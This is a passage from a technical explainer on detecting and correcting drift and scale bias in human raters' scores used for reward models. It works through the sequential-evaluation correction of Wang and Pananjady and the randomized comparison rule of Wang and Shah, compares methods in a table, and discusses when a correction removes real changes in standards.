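Vloeberghs and colleagues, Gupta and Brody, and Uto all report tests on material other than preference data, such as perceptual decisions and essays. Afsharrad and colleagues' method is closer to these equations because it estimates the cut-offs between strength grades from preference data, but it keeps those cut-offs fixed over time. How well a changing threshold would work in a reward model is therefore uncertain, even though each part of the equations is standard.

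### Correcting scores for their place in the sequence

Some drift occurs because raters are still learning what range of quality to expect. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this by showing 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time. The workers placed each circle in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They could not change earlier answers, and accurate answers earned a bonus. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

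Workers gave less extreme scores at the beginning. They scored the two smallest circles higher early on than later, and the largest circle somewhat lower. This resembles the hedging by document assessors who saved extreme grades for later. In a second experiment, 50 workers judged ten circles each, and the last five were always large. On a scale from 1 to 10, workers gave these last five an average of 9.0 when they followed five small circles, but 6.8 when they followed the same five large circles in a different order.

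The researchers' model assumes that a worker compares each item only with those already seen:

score = r / (t + 1) + noise

t is the item's position and r is its rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The formula is the rank half of range-frequency theory. The first item always gets 1/2, since the rater has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady proved that, if every order is equally likely, these scores are a rater's best possible guesses of where the items will end up in the full ranking. A rater can therefore produce biased scores while doing the task as well as possible.

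Suppose the circles arrive in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest. Without noise, their scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1/3. The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score. Wang and Pananjady tested almost this situation with 50 workers. Of the 25 who correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was larger than the first, 16 had not given it a higher score.

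The correction reconstructs the ranking one item at a time. For each score, it finds the rank that best matches the score at that position in the sequence, then inserts the item at that rank. In the example, the fifth score is 1/3, which equals 2/6, so the last circle must have ranked second from the bottom. Inserting it just above the first circle gives the correct order.

If the model is right and there is no noise, the correction always recovers the true ranking. Sorting by the raw scores can misplace items by a fixed fraction of the list on average, however long the list is. With noise of at most δ in each score and a random order, the average displacement after correction is at most proportional to δ. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The error for any single position is at most proportional to δ times the logarithm of the number of items, so early items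 are not misplaced much more than late ones.

The correction did less well on the real scores from all 120 orders, where the raw scores already ranked the circles well and the correction made the rankings worse. This is probably because the algorithm ignores each worker's first score, and even that score contained information. Workers had seen sample shapes in the instructions and could guess that no circle would be larger than the screen.

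The algorithm can also misinterpret the second score. Suppose a worker judges sizes correctly from the start and gives the smallest circle 1/6, then the next smallest 2/6. The raw scores are in the right order, but under the model, a score of 2/6 in second position means "smaller than the one before", so the algorithm reverses the two circles.

Wang and Pananjady therefore let the analyst specify how many items a worker is assumed to have already seen. In the example, assuming ten earlier items is enough to keep the two circles in the right order. Assuming five or ten, the correction beat the raw scores both in the experiment with ten circles and in the one where the last circle was easy to misrank. Both experiments used orders that produce strong bias. The correction did harm on the 120 orders taken together, which resemble a properly shuffled project.

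The right number of earlier items is hard to know. The researchers suggest choosing it so that two raters who saw the same sequence agree as closely as possible after correction, although raters with the same bias may agree because of that bias. They recommend using the method to decide which cases to review again, not to replace the raw scores. The model is also of little use for lasting drift, because after several hundred items r/(t + 1) is very close to an item's true percentile and the correction changes almost nothing.

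### Making no assumption about the scale

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, ask how much an analyst can learn from scores while knowing almost nothing about how reviewers use the scale. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores, so one reviewer may use only the top of the scale while another stretches small differences into large ones.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The better item gets the higher score if the lenient reviewer scores it (0.9 to 0.1), but the lower score if the strict reviewer does (0.3 to 0.8). Always choosing the item with the higher score is therefore right half the time, the same as tossing a coin. Wang and Shah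 proved that no fixed rule is guaranteed to do better than chance.

A rule that includes some randomness can beat it. Let D be the gap between the two scores. The rule picks the item with the higher score with probability

½ × [1 + D / (1 + D)]

In the example, when the higher score is right, the gap is 0.8 and the rule picks the better item 72% of the time. When the higher score is wrong, the gap is 0.5 and the rule picks the better item 33% of the time, for an average of 52.8%. The rule works because, whenever the higher score is right in one assignment and wrong in the other, the gap is larger in the assignment where it is right.

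The same proof applies to one rater in two sessions, if her scale stays fixed within each session and the replies are randomly assigned to sessions. The gain of 2.8 points in this example is small, but it doesn't depend on any model of the drift, so scores from different sessions contain some information about which reply is better even if the rater's scale has changed in an unknown way. A developer who assumes a simple shift in strictness can gain much more if the assumption is right, but may do worse than a coin toss if it is wrong.

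| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction (Lak and colleagues) | Ordered answers with outcomes or difficulty | Only drift links a choice to the one before it | Replaces real habits with false ones |
| Threshold tracking (Vloeberghs and colleagues) | About 500 ordered answers per person, with a measure of the evidence | Thresholds wander at random around a fixed average | Mistakes unmeasured changes in the items for drift |
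| Rater-by-period strictness (Uto) | Rater and period for each score, with overlap or random order | Each period's items are comparable | Attributes better items to more lenient raters |
| Changing accuracy (Tu and colleagues) | Several labels per item, in order | Other workers' labels reveal the right answer | Penalizes the rater who didn't drift with the group |
| Insertion by rank (Wang and Pananjady) | One rater's whole sequence of scores | Raters judge items relative to those already seen | Overcorrects raters who already know the scale |
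| Randomized choice (Wang and Shah) | Scores for randomly assigned items | Better items get higher scores from the same rater | Gains little, and gives no absolute standard |

### When a correction removes something real

The crudest correction subtracts each rater's or each hour's average from the scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried adjusting for reviewers' strictness and found it "significantly harmful". A reviewer who scores only a few papers may have a low average because the papers were weak, and the adjustment then gives those papers credit they don't deserve.

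Whether this kind of adjustment helps depends on how much raters differ and how many items each one judges. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the papers' true quality, assuming that quality and the noise in each score both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of strictness | Raw scores | Adjusted, 5 papers each | Adjusted, 20 papers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
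| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

When each reviewer has only five papers and reviewers differ modestly in strictness, the adjustment does more harm than good. The same arithmetic applies to a project that treats each hour of a rater's day as a separate reviewer. Shorter blocks follow the drift more closely but contain fewer items. Hierarchical models, such as those of Uto and of Vloeberghs and colleagues, reduce this problem by making only small adjustments when there is little data.

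More data won't help if the correction removes a change that the developer wanted to keep. Suppose a tax rule changes in June, and raters start to reject replies that give the old rate. Overall approval falls from 50% to 45%. A model with a shared threshold for each month could attribute the fall to raters becoming stricter by 0.2, and add 0.2 to the score of every June reply to compensate. Replies about cooking would then score too high, and the penalty for outdated tax advice would be too small.

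Raters' standards can also change for good reasons, as they did for the developers whom Shankar and colleagues observed and perhaps for voters on Chatbot Arena. The labels can't determine which standard is right. Adjusting them all to the first week's standard would discard what people had learned since then, while adjusting them to the last week's would apply later expectations to replies judged by earlier ones. Suppose raters' threshold rose from 0 to 0.5 during a project. A reply with a quality of 0.25 would get 56% approval by the first standard and 44% by the last, so a filter with a 50% cut-off would pass it under one correction and block it under the other.

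A developer can check whether a correction finds drift where there is none by shuffling the recorded order of each rater's labels, which destroys any real drift, and fitting the model again. If the model finds about as much drift as before, the original estimate was probably noise. The developer can also add a known drift to part of the data and see whether the model recovers it, much as Uto did with instructed raters. These checks test the estimate of drift, but to decide whether to remove the drift, someone has to reread a sample of early and late labels and judge which ones better match what the project is meant to measure.
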